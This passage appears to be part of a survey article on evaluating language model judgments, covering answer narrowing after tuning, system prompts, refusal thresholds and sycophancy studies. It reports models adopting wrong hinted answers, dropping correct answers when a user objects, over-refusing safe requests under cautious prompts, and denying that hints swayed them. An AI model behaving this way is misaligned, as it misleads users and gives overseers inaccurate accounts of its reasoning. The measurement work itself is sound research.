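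Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, found the same narrowing when the prompt asked for a random whole number. Instead of sampling answers, Ansari calculated the probability of every number in the range. Base models saw two solved examples before supplying a number. To make the tuned models comparable, Ansari began their replies with "Answer:". All 15 tuned models spread their probability less evenly than their base models did. When the range was 1 to 30, the tuned Gemma 3 4B gave practically all of its probability to 17, while its base model gave 17 about the same probability as any other number.

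The prefix "Answer:" did not work for every model. One tuned Mistral model almost never wrote a number and then stopped, so Ansari had to exclude that model. The same prefix had made base models unusable in the bargaining game.

Tuning also changed which numbers the models avoided. When choosing from 1 to 100, base models picked multiples of 10 nearly as often as random choice would, while tuned models hardly ever picked them. The favourite number varied from model to model, so tuning did not make them all favour 17. A model that always answers 17 isn't expressing a view about 17, and a tuned model could likewise give the same verdict on the thermostat question every time without having a stance on it.

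### Answering as a person and predicting people

The narrowing matters less if the evaluator asks for the whole distribution at once. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to reproduce the results of a 2019 US survey of economic opinions. In the first, a model answered each question 100 times in its own words, as if it were a survey participant, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's four options. In the second, the model predicted what percentage of people had chosen each option. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real results, for the public as a whole and six groups within it.

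| Pair | Answering, base | Answering, tuned | Predicting, base | Predicting, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Base models did better at answering as people, and tuned models did better at predicting them in two of the three pairs. But an even split over the four options would score 0.271, so the base models' answers were hardly closer to the survey than an even split. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues raised this problem, that a model answering at random can look like a divided public. Grief-Albert and colleagues have some evidence that the base models' answers were not random. The answers differed between groups such as Democrats and Republicans in much the same pattern as people's did, although the differences were only about 70% as large. The tuned models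 roughly doubled those differences.

The prompts again differed by model: base models continued an interview transcript, while tuned models were told to simulate a participant. Between 13% and 21% of the base models' replies were unusable. Jang and colleagues found that most of the narrowing remained when the prompt stayed fixed, so the prompts alone probably don't explain the result.

Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of people and asked how each would answer another set of opinion questions. When they repeated a request 50 times, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of the person-question pairs. Varying the option order and the wording between requests reduced the error between the overall results and the survey from 0.46 to 0.36, and asking for the percentages directly reduced it to 0.22.

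An evaluator can similarly ask a tuned model what share of people would call a thermostat an agent. But the answer is a prediction about people, and it may differ from how the model itself applies the word.

### Bias, spread and content

An early attempt to measure how tuning affects sensitivity to the prompt gave mixed results. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, took the reply that a model gave to one version of a prompt and checked how much its log-probability changed under another version:

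sensitivity = average of |log P(y | x) − log P(y | x′)| / L

Here y is the reply to prompt x, x′ is another version of that prompt, and L is the number of tokens in the reply. If a one-token reply has a probability of 60% under one version and 30% under the other, that pair contributes 0.69.

Chatterjee and colleagues compared four matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. When the layout of multiple-choice questions changed, the tuned model was less sensitive than its base in three pairs and more sensitive in the fourth. When the wording of open-ended requests changed, the tuned model was more sensitive in all four. Adding one solved example cut the base Mistral's sensitivity to layout from 1.22 to 0.20, but the tuned Mistral's only from 1.46 to 1.39. The kind of tuning also mattered. When they trained Llama 2 7B on a collection with many multiple-choice questions in varied layouts,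 its sensitivity to layout fell to 0.23, compared with 0.81 for the ordinary chat version.

Results like these are easier to reconcile if we treat response bias, the spread of answers and their content as separate things that tuning can change. Tuning can also change how far a model defers to its user. Huang's curve for moral dilemmas has a parameter for each of the first three: m for the pull toward a label, s for how sharply the model decides, and θ for its stance. Bhatt and Ivanova found a smaller pull toward a label after tuning. Jang and colleagues found more tightly concentrated answers, as a smaller s would produce, and Shapira and colleagues found changes in content.

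A smaller s could leave every answer the same and still raise the sensitivity that Chatterjee and colleagues measured. On Huang's curve, the log-odds of "yes" are (θ + m)/s, so if a rewording shifts θ + m by the same amount, halving s doubles the change in log-odds. A tuned model can therefore be more sensitive on this measure but change its verdict less often, as Ok and colleagues found for most tuned models when they reordered the options.

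Under the same formula, tuning could reduce label bias on factual questions and increase it on dilemmas. Suppose a model has a slight pull toward "no" (m = −0.1) that tuning leaves unchanged, while s falls from 0.5 to 0.05. On a clear case with θ = 0.8, the probability of "yes" rises from 80% to nearly 100%, and the pull has almost no effect. On a borderline case with θ = 0, the probability falls from 45% to 12%. A base model that was nearly undecided about thermostats would usually say "no" after tuning, even though neither its stance nor its pull toward the word had changed. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require fitting the curve to the base and tuned versions of the same models.

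## System prompts and access settings: 18 value dilemmas

A model may answer the same question differently when its access configuration (the client, system prompt and reasoning setting) changes, even if its weights do not. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) found that the same model could look neutral or committed depending on the software used.

The researchers wrote 18 dilemmas that no law or rule settles. Each sets one value against another, such as loyalty against fairness or candour against care. The prompts were in Korean and asked for a single letter. Nine models from five companies answered each dilemma 40 times, with the A and B labels swapped for 20 of those.

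### A fixed letter that looks like neutrality

For each dilemma, the researchers calculated P, the share of the 40 answers that chose one designated side. They summarised a model's choices with an extremity index:

extremity = average over dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

The index is 1 if the model always chooses the same side of each dilemma and 0 if it splits its answers evenly on every one. Evaluators commonly take a low value of such an index to mean that the model lacks commitment.

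Suppose three models each answer the thermostat question 40 times, and P is the share of "Yes" answers:

| | "Yes" when it is at A | "Yes" when it is at B | P | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "Yes" | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Has no preference | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always answers B | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0.50 | 0 |

If a model always picks the same letter, swapping the labels makes it look neutral instead of firmly "Yes" or "No". Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times on a dilemma about fairness and the total good. On the same dilemma, Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the labels changed and chose the same side 93% of the time.

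Won and colleagues therefore report position lock alongside extremity. They count a dilemma as locked if the model's more frequent letter is the same in both orders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas and had an extremity of 0.06. Opus 4.8 was locked on 11 (extremity 0.34) and Claude Sonnet 5 on 9 (0.48). The other six models were locked on at most four, with extremities from 0.77 to 0.95. The correlation between the two measures was −0.986, largely because of how they are calculated. A locked dilemma has a P near 0.5, so it adds almost nothing to extremity.

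Some locks will also appear by chance. A model that picks at random gets a majority of As in 20 answers with probability 0.412, a majority of Bs with the same probability, and a tie otherwise. The chance of the same majority in both orders is:

2 × 0.412² = 0.339

A model with no preference for any side or letter would therefore seem locked on about 6 of the 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek's 18 and Opus's 11 are clearly above that, but Sonnet's 9 could be due to chance.

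The majority rule also discards useful information. A model that picks at random answers B about 20 times out of 40, while a fully locked one gives the same letter all 40 times, so counting the letters would often distinguish the two. DeepSeek answered B on 95% of all draws, which rules out random choice.

A scoring error produced one false lock. The researchers' first program accepted an A or B from anywhere in a reply. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or hedged in 26 of its 40 replies, writing, for instance, "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B", and the program extracted a letter from those replies too. The lock disappeared when the researchers accepted only replies that began with A or B.

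### Opus 4.8 through three access paths

The first set of Claude answers came through Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line program. The researchers then put the same dilemmas to the models through the API, the channel that lets software send prompts to a model directly. They did this once with reasoning off and once with reasoning allowed at the maximum setting. The results for Opus 4.8 were:

| Access path | Position lock | Extremity |
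|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.61 (11 of 18) | 0.34 |
| API, reasoning off | 0.39 (7 of 18) | 0.66 |
| API, reasoning allowed | 0.22 (4 of 18) | 0.64 |

An evaluator using only Claude Code would have described Opus as uncommitted on these values, while one using the API would have found it fairly decided. Sonnet 5 changed similarly. The researchers first ran DeepSeek through a client that left it little room to reason. When they switched to direct access with reasoning, its lock fell from 1.00 to 0.22 and its extremity rose from 0.06 to 0.63.

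Reasoning is a plausible explanation for DeepSeek's results but a poor one for Opus's. Won and colleagues at one point say that Claude Code suppressed Opus's reasoning, but they also say that reasoning was off in both of the first two conditions, and Opus's extremity nearly doubled between those two. In the third condition, Opus reasoned on only 127 of 720 prompts, and never on nine of the dilemmas. The further drop from seven locked dilemmas to four could easily be chance.

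They later varied the reasoning effort of a newer model, Claude Opus 5, using English prompts. The model reasoned on none of the prompts at the lowest setting and on 21.8% at the highest, but its extremity and lock barely changed. It was never locked on more than one dilemma, so reasoning had hardly any lock to remove. Reasoning did reduce the pull toward "no" in some models Huang tested, so its effect seems to depend on the model and the bias.

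The effect of the client also varied. Between the original client and the API, the average absolute change in P was 0.31 for Opus and between 0.17 and 0.26 for the other three Claude models. It was only 0.01 for GPT-5.5 and 0.05 for GPT-5.4, which the researchers had first reached through a different client. But P for GPT-5.5 changed by 0.25 when they tried another client, so the small changes don't show that OpenAI's models are generally insensitive to access. If a study reaches each company's models through that company's usual client, the clients may account for what looks like a difference between companies.

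Changing the language of the prompt had effects of a similar size. When the team translated the dilemmas into English, the average change in P was between 0.15 and 0.26 for the eight models they retested, and each model changed sides on two to six of the 18 dilemmas. Opus's extremity rose from 0.66 to 0.82. It also reasoned on 78% of the English prompts, compared with 21% of the Korean ones. Translation may alter a dilemma's meaning, so some of these changes may be reasonable responses to a slightly different question.

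### Adding only a system prompt

Access paths can differ in several ways at once, so Won and colleagues ran a control through the API in which the only change was adding a system prompt of the kind that agent software uses. The average absolute change in P was 0.17 for Opus and 0.13 for Sonnet.

These averages would be above zero even if the system prompt did nothing, because 40 answers give only a rough estimate of P. If a model were evenly split on every dilemma, noise alone would produce an average change of about 0.09. The change from noise would be smaller for models with firmer preferences, and both models had firmer preferences through the API. The system prompt therefore probably did change the answers, though by less than the raw averages.

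The system prompt had a clearer effect on refusals. Without it, Opus refused 85 of 720 requests, typically replying that a single letter would distort a judgment that depended on the situation, or that it wasn't the one entitled to decide. With the system prompt, it refused none. Sonnet never refused in either condition, so this result comes from one model. Opus also never refused in Claude Code, so an evaluator working only there would not have seen that the model sometimes objects to the question. For the thermostat question, the evaluator would miss replies in which the model asks what "agent" means.

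The control shows that a system prompt can change a model's choices and stop it from refusing, but not that a system prompt caused the position lock in Claude Code. If a system prompt of this kind were the cause, adding it should have made Opus's API answers more like its Claude Code answers. Instead, the average distance between them rose from 0.31 to 0.34. Claude Code's own system prompt may have a different effect, or something else in the program may matter. Won and colleagues also report how far the added prompt moved the answers, but not whether it increased position lock.

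Others have also failed to reproduce a product's behaviour through the API. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through their websites and through the API, within seconds of each other. Accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher through the API. They then varied the API models' sampling and reasoning settings and gave them system prompts that had been published online as the chat products' own. This changed some results but did not reliably close the gap. The published prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the companies don't reveal whether the website and the API run the same version of a model.

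The direction of the difference can also vary. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used 1,000 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each pair told one conflict from both sides, and for each story the model had to judge the narrator "at fault" or "not at fault" without explanation. With reasoning off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged both narrators "not at fault" in 82.3% of pairs through the API and 43% through its website. In free replies, however, the websites were generally more sycophantic by the study's measures. A model that judges both narrators "not at fault" may be agreeing with whoever is speaking, but it could equally be favoring that label, and this count cannot distinguish between the two.

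### Sensitivity and criterion

When a system prompt changes a model's answers, it may have helped the model tell the cases apart or made one answer more likely for all of them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgments, has a separate measure for each effect. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a judge tells two kinds of case apart. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the judge requires before giving a particular answer.

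Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied this to refusals. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A lower c means the model refuses more readily. In an invented example, a model gets one of two additions to its system prompt:

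| | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 84% | 16% | 1.99 | 0 |
| "When in doubt, refuse" | 93% | 31% | 1.97 | −0.49 |
| Facts that help it recognise danger | 93% | 7% | 2.95 | 0 |

Both additions raise refusals of unsafe requests to 93%, so they would score the same on a test with only unsafe requests. But the first also makes the model refuse more safe requests, while the second makes it better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

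The experiment tested each of 13 models in 73 configurations, 72 with different system prompts and one with none. The prompts were grouped into eight families with different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. Each family had three levels of detail, with three wordings at each level. One vague prompt in the refusal family was "Be safety-first when responding." More detailed prompts described when to refuse, and the most detailed also included instructions for uncertain cases.

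After allowing for differences between models and levels of prompt detail, the prompt family explained 29% of the remaining variation in the criterion and 8% of that in sensitivity. The average criterion was 0.55 with prompts that favoured answering and 0.30 with prompts that favoured refusing, and it was lower with the latter in all 13 models. At a sensitivity of 2.4, close to the average, that drop would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. More detailed prompts also lowered the criterion, from 0.51 to 0.36, but had no reliable effect on sensitivity.

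Telling a model to refuse made it refuse more, as expected, but extra detail about when to refuse did not make the models more discerning. The evidence comes mostly from open models, since GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each contributed only 28 to 30 requests to this analysis. Leaving those three out made the contrast between criterion and sensitivity larger.

The scoring is a greater concern. Llama 3.1 8B classified the replies without seeing the requests, and its final labels matched those of one human rater on only 72 of 105 replies. The analysis also counted a clarifying question as a failure to refuse. A prompt that made a model ask about a suspicious request instead of refusing it could therefore lower the model's measured sensitivity, even if the model recognised the danger just as well.

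### From refusals to concepts

To calculate d′ and c, Gupta and Tanwisuth needed to know which requests were unsafe. There is no such answer key for agency, and if popular opinion were used instead, d′ would measure only agreement with that opinion.

The criterion also means something different for a concept. Suppose two people rank a dog, a thermostat and a pebble in the same order, from most to least an agent, but one uses the word "agent" for both the dog and the thermostat while the other uses it only for the dog. Their thresholds differ, but it would be odd to call that a response bias, because where someone draws the line is part of how they apply the concept. A system prompt that moves the line may therefore have changed the stance itself, at least for that conversation.

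Whether the change is legitimate depends on the prompt. A model should follow a definition, such as one that reserves "agent" for beings with beliefs. "Be careful with unclear requests" has nothing to do with agency, so if it changes the model's answer for thermostats from "yes" to "no", the model's threshold is unstable. General instructions like this would probably disturb the threshold more than the ranking, as they did with refusals, because they contain no information about which objects are more agent-like. Nobody appears to have tested this for concepts, and a definition could easily change the ranking too.

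A prompt can also supply information that ought to move the criterion. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts were by a human or an AI, and varied the share of AI texts stated in the prompt. If that share rises from 50% to 80%, the odds of "AI" rise from 1 to 4, so an ideal judge would multiply its own odds for every text by four. Base models adjusted too little, and most post-trained models too much. We can't calculate the correct shift in this way for a sentence such as "You are a careful assistant".

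With yes/no questions, unlike free-text refusals, part of the criterion may be a bias toward one answer word. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, separated the two. They asked open models whether using a tool was a wise choice, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and calculated the right answer from a rule about how much closer the tool would bring the room to normal. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could measure well, 18 answered "yes" less often than the rule warranted.

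Dong and colleagues also reversed the question, asking for example whether using the tool was a mistake. As in Huang's method for moral dilemmas, half the sum of the two criteria gives the threshold, and half their difference gives the bias toward "no". In 4 of the 16 models tested this way, the apparent caution came almost entirely from this bias. The other 12 were still cautious after it was removed. Dong and colleagues varied the question, not the system prompt, but the same check would show whether a system prompt had changed a model's threshold for "agent" or only its bias toward "no".

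### Empty, generic, role-giving and answer-restricting prompts

System prompts differ so much that it makes little sense to ask how sensitive a model is to them in general. Even when an evaluator leaves the system prompt out, the software may insert a default, as it does for Dream-7B. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports a default for the Qwen2.5 models but not for Qwen3, so comparing the two without a system prompt requires overriding the Qwen2.5 default.

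Generic prompts seem to have small effects on average. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which scores how well assistants support users' ability to make their own decisions, tested nine models with no system prompt and with "You are a helpful, accurate, and respectful assistant." The prompt changed each model's score by at most 3.9 percentage points and raised only five of the nine scores. These scores are averages over many replies, so individual replies may have changed more.

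Small differences in wording also mattered little in a survey experiment. In *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) gave three models half of a person's survey answers and had them predict the rest on a five-point scale. Four system prompts asked for consistency in different words, for example by mentioning the person's values or "a coherent personality", and another prompt told the model to contradict the earlier answers. The table shows chance-corrected agreement with the real answers of 100 people, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

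| Model | Four prompts asking for consistency | Prompt asking for contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.61 to 0.62 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.57 to 0.59 | −0.42 |
| Mistral 4 Small | 0.53 to 0.56 | −0.33 |

A model that ignored the earlier answers would score about 0, so the values well below 0 show that the models inferred which answers would fit the person. The system prompt led them to avoid those answers instead of choosing them.

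These results are compatible with the larger shifts that Won and colleagues found. The four consistency prompts all gave the models the same task, whereas the agent-style prompt added an instruction where there had been none. The survey models also had a person's earlier answers to guide them, and the models facing the value dilemmas had no similar information.

An answer-restricting prompt lists the replies a model may give. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* tested one on Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, in 2026, using a set of online comments. Without a system prompt or solved examples, nearly all of the model's replies broke the required format. With a system prompt restricting it to "True" or "False", the model almost always complied, and its answers changed little however many examples the prompt contained. This makes scoring easier, but as Opus's missing refusals show, when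 a model always complies, the evaluator may no longer be able to tell from its replies that a question doesn't suit it.

System prompts that assign a role seem to change a model's internal processing the most. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared the activity inside 17 models with and without each of 20 system prompts. In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a role, such as a Shakespearean actor, clearly changed an average of 50% of the layers. Prompts about format changed 45%, and prompts about safety changed only 7%, compared with 5% for minimal prompts. The study measured behaviour by how much the wording of free replies overlapped, not by forced choices. A small internal change can still matter for a choice, since Gupta and Tanwisuth found that prompts about refusing shifted the refusal criterion in every model they tested.

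A role can also change what a question means. A model told "You are a biologist" may use a biologist's sense of "agent". If it does, a different answer about thermostats is not an error. Other roles directly favour one of the options. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) deliberately used one such role, "You are a fair assistant", as a hint in a dilemma about fairness.

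## Suggested answers: how a hint in the prompt moves the choice

A role such as "You are a fair assistant" only implies which option to choose, but users often name one outright, for instance by writing that they think the answer is B or that a teacher chose B. To measure the effect of such a hint, an evaluator has to ask every question at least twice, with and without the hint.

### The same wrong answer from different sources

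In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) asked four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 each in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. For each question, they picked one wrong option at random and used it in every misleading hint. A typical hint was "A subject expert chose option C", placed just before the request for a single letter. Other versions attributed the same option to most people, a student, another AI assistant, or a source that is correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Two hints named the correct option instead, one version added an irrelevant sentence, and one added nothing. The 11 versions of each question produced 220,000 outputs across the four models, with reasoning turned off where possible.

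Counting how often a model picks the hinted option would overstate the hint's effect, because the model would sometimes have picked that option anyway. Ravikiran and Vohra therefore compared each hinted question with its neutral version and counted only the questions that the model had answered correctly without a hint:

adoption rate = (correct without the hint, hinted option with it) / (correct without the hint, any valid answer with it)

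The share of answers that match a wrong hint can differ greatly from the adoption rate. GPT-5.4 chose the hinted wrong option in 21.4% of its valid answers, but its adoption rate was 10.1%. The table gives adoption rates by source.

| Model | Expert | Most people | Student | Another AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 14.5% | 11.1% |
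| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.4% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 34.7% | 18.1% |

Across all four models, the rate was 41.1% for the expert and 12.5% for the majority. The expert had the most influence on every model, but the order of the other sources varied between models. The student's hint also used the verb "guessed", while the others used "chose".

The small rates are hard to interpret. Some correct answers were probably lucky guesses, and a model might have switched to the same wrong option without any hint. The answers to the version with the irrelevant sentence could show how often that happens, but Ravikiran and Vohra don't report it. Claude's 1.3% rate for hints from another AI may therefore not be an effect of the hint, but such switching can hardly explain the gap between the expert and majority hints. Adoption also varied by language (Claude's was 3.8% in English and 24.0%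 in Tamil), but the questions weren't translations of one another, so language may not be the reason.

### Hints in both directions

When a question has no answer key, the hint can't be attached to a wrong option, but it can favour each option in turn, as in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. In its main task, models from five families chose which of two groups to save from death, such as three young people or five old ones. The researchers varied the sizes of the groups and the order of the options, and ran each model with and without reasoning. Every hint came in two versions that differed only in the group they favoured.

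The table shows how much each kind of hint changed the share of choices going to the group it favoured, ignoring the direction of the change. The last column shows how many of the statistically clear effects went against the hint, which the researchers call backfiring.

| Hint | Average change, points | Clear effects that backfired |
|---|---|---|
| Three examples in which the smaller group was saved | 21.1 | 9.0% |
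| A role as a member of the group | 18.8 | 5.0% |
| What a "helpful and thoughtful" AI would favour | 16.2 | 31.4% |
| The choice would make the user happy | 15.6 | 8.1% |
| The user's own preference | 15.6 | 10.1% |
| A survey result | 10.7 | 30.9% |
| Something the user "heard somewhere" | 6.7 | 37.5% |

The change averaged 15.0 points, with 17.7 on BBQ questions without their "unknown" option and 12.3 on a set of everyday dilemmas. Repeating the prompts that had no hint changed the results by only 1.1 to 2.5 points, so noise explains little of the effect.

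A small pilot with GPT-5.2 shows what a test in one direction can miss. After a disaster, the model had to decide which patients to treat first: those who had come by private ambulance from a residential community or those who had walked over from a bus station. Without a hint, it chose the bus station patients 47% of the time. When the prompt added that the chief of emergency medicine preferred to treat them first, the figure rose to 81%. An evaluator who stopped there would conclude that the model defers to authority. But when the chief preferred the ambulance patients, the model chose the bus station patients even more often, 88% of the time. We can separate the two influences much as Huang separated stance from bias:

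following the hint = (81 − 88) / 2 = −3.5 points

effect of either hint = (81 + 88) / 2 − 47 = +37.5 points

The model hardly followed the chief. Mentioning a preference for either group made it favour the people on foot, perhaps because it made fairness more prominent. An evaluator who compared only the two hinted prompts would have made the opposite mistake and found almost no effect, because the shift common to both cancels out.

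Backfiring made up 17.7% of the clear effects in the main task and 10.5% on BBQ, but only 0.2% on the everyday dilemmas, where the hints named a value such as honesty instead of an option. The share also varied widely by model. Without reasoning, backfiring made up about three-quarters of the clear effects on GPT-5.2 in the main task and on BBQ, compared with 2% to 3% for DeepSeek V3.2.

A model that looks neutral without hints can still be much easier to push one way than the other. Hints in the two directions had clearly unequal effects in 44.4% of the main-task settings where the model had shown no detectable preference, and in 39.3% of such settings on BBQ. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast had no detectable preference between saving men and saving women. Telling it that it was female made it save the women 99% of the time, but telling it that it was male changed nothing, so a test of only the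 male role would have missed the effect.

Asking a model whether a hint affected it is a poor substitute for testing hints in both directions. In a follow-up on trials where hints had backfired, 78% of the time the models recognised the hint but denied that it had affected their choice.

In the main task, reasoning weakened the effect of emotional appeals, user preferences and roles by an average of 65%, measured in log-odds, but more than tripled the effect of the examples. In their written reasoning, models often took the examples as evidence of a hidden rule for the task, which may explain the increase. If solved examples all have the same answer, an evaluator who adds them to a concept question only to show the reply format may therefore be giving the model a strong hint.

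### Stories that favour neither option

Text can shift a model's judgment without mentioning any of the options. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), Shaw, Hahn and colleagues placed short, unrelated stories before moral questions. They used ten pleasant stories (about a picnic, for example), ten neutral ones (getting ready for work) and ten unpleasant ones (a foul smell), along with 30 pictures sorted the same way. The moral scenario after each story began with "Later" to separate the two further.

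On scenarios with a clearly better action, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B chose that action by over 30 points on average. But every kind of story lowered it in this model. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by not much more than 10 points in any model, so most of Llama's drop came from having any story in the prompt rather than from its unpleasantness.

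Mood still had some effect. When Qwen3 4B judged whether other people's everyday actions were wrong, unpleasant stories raised the probability of "It's wrong" by over 15 points compared with neutral ones. For GPT-4.1, the largest model tested, many shifts were not statistically significant, and pictures had much weaker effects than stories. Reasoning reduced the effect but didn't remove it, and telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help.

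Shaw and colleagues admit that what counts as morally irrelevant is open to dispute. A story about an inconsiderate roommate might reasonably affect a prediction of what the narrator will do next, and some of Qwen's written reasoning treated the question as such a prediction.

### When the log-odds move but the answer stays

All of these hints can also act on a model without changing its recorded answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, therefore measure two things. The gap is how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one in log-odds, and the push is how much of that lead the suggestion removes:

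gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

The answer can change to the suggested one only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose two models answer "No" to the thermostat question, and the evaluator then adds "I think the answer is Yes":

| | Gap before | Push | Gap after | Probability of "No" | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
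| Loosely held answer | 1 | 2 | −1 | 73% → 27% | Changes to "Yes" |
| Firmly held answer | 8 | 4 | 4 | 99.97% → 98.2% | Stays "No" |

In this invented example, the suggestion shifts the second model's log-odds twice as much as the first's, but the second model would appear unaffected if we counted only changed answers.

The example resembles a real difference between base and post-trained models. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of models from five families, from the base model to the final release, on factual multiple-choice questions. Post-training made the typical lead of a model's answer over the runner-up about 2 to 20 times larger, while accuracy generally changed much less. When the question came with a user's suggestion, post-trained models changed their answers less often than their base models, even though the suggestion pushed them at least as strongly. Counting only changed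 answers would therefore suggest that post-training had made the models more independent.

Much of the effect came from simply naming a letter. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" does not recommend B, but it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer is B. A test of deference therefore needs a control prompt that mentions the option without recommending it, which Ravikiran and Vohra's design lacks.

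### Where the deference comes from

The base models that Yao and colleagues tested already gave more weight to some sources than to others, even though people often blame sycophancy on preference training, in which raters reward agreeable replies. In every family, a professor's suggestion shifted the base model's choice more than a suggestion from a stranger who is almost always wrong. The researchers made ten such comparisons of sources and wordings on four sets of questions, and the base model and its final release agreed on the direction of the difference in 196 of 200 cases. Post-training mostly made the differences larger, though it hardly did so in the Llama 3.1 family.

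Giving in to an objection had a different origin. After a model had answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers. The released models dropped more than half of the answers they were least confident in, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most confident in. However, base models aren't trained for conversation, so some of their apparent steadiness may be a tendency to repeat a letter already in the text.

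Objections that named an alternative had an even stronger effect. Post-trained models followed "I think the answer is B" on 12% to 52% of questions when it came with the question, and on 61% to 100% when it came as a reply to their answer. At every stage of post-training, OLMo-2 changed even its firmest answers every time. These figures come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, though in a check on the larger Llama and Qwen models, the effect of a suggestion in the prompt did not shrink with size.

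Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour inside Llama 3.1 8B. Such models process text in layers, each containing attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers chose questions that the tuned model answered correctly until a user suggested a wrong option. They then ran each question with the suggestion, but replaced part of the model's internal activity with activity recorded without the suggestion. If this restored the correct answer, the replaced part had been carrying the suggestion's influence.

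The suggestion reached the end of the prompt at around layer 12, but the model began retrieving its answer only at layer 17. Replacing the output of four early heads cut the share of questions on which the model followed the suggestion from 100% to 13.5%. Mostly the same heads carried the suggestion when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, so they weren't just copying a letter. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", mostly different heads were involved, and some seemed to suppress the original answer. This fits the finding that deferring to a hint and backing down after an objection are separate behaviours.

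Seven of the ten most important early heads were the same in the base and tuned versions. Restoring one of the tuned model's top ten heads undid an average of 11.6% of the suggestion's effect in the tuned model and 5.1% in the base model. Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies a mechanism that already exists. But choosing the heads that were strongest in the tuned model exaggerates the difference, and across all early heads the increase was closer to a third. The percentages are also shares of each model's own shift, so they can rise because the suggestion acts through fewer heads, even if its total effect is the same. They therefore don't contradict the small changes that Yao and colleagues found in the Llama family.

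### When deferring is reasonable

Following a hint may not be an error, because an expert's answer is evidence. In Ravikiran and Vohra's tests, models scored 49.2% without a hint. When an expert endorsed the right option, 84.9% of the models' valid answers were correct. The models could not know which experts the researchers had made up.

We can use probability theory to calculate how much a hint should count. Suppose a model gives option A 80% and option B 10% on a question with four options, and an independent source that is correct 90% of the time chooses B. If the source's errors fall evenly on the wrong options, it chooses B with probability 0.9 when B is correct and 0.1/3 = 0.033 when A is correct. The hint is 27 times more likely if B is correct than if A is. This changes the odds from 8:1 in favor of A to 27:8 in favor of B, so the model should switch to B. For a source that is correct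 20% of the time, the two probabilities are 0.2 and 0.267, so the hint is slight evidence against B.

Ravikiran and Vohra's hints with stated reliability allow a rough comparison:

| Adoption rate when the source is correct | 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

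Gemma seems to weigh the source's record, and Claude does too, to a lesser degree. Qwen follows good and bad sources alike, and treating the hint as evidence can't justify this. GPT-5.4's low rates look robust, but ignoring a source that is correct 90% of the time could also be a mistake. To say which rates are right, we would need to know how confident each model was.

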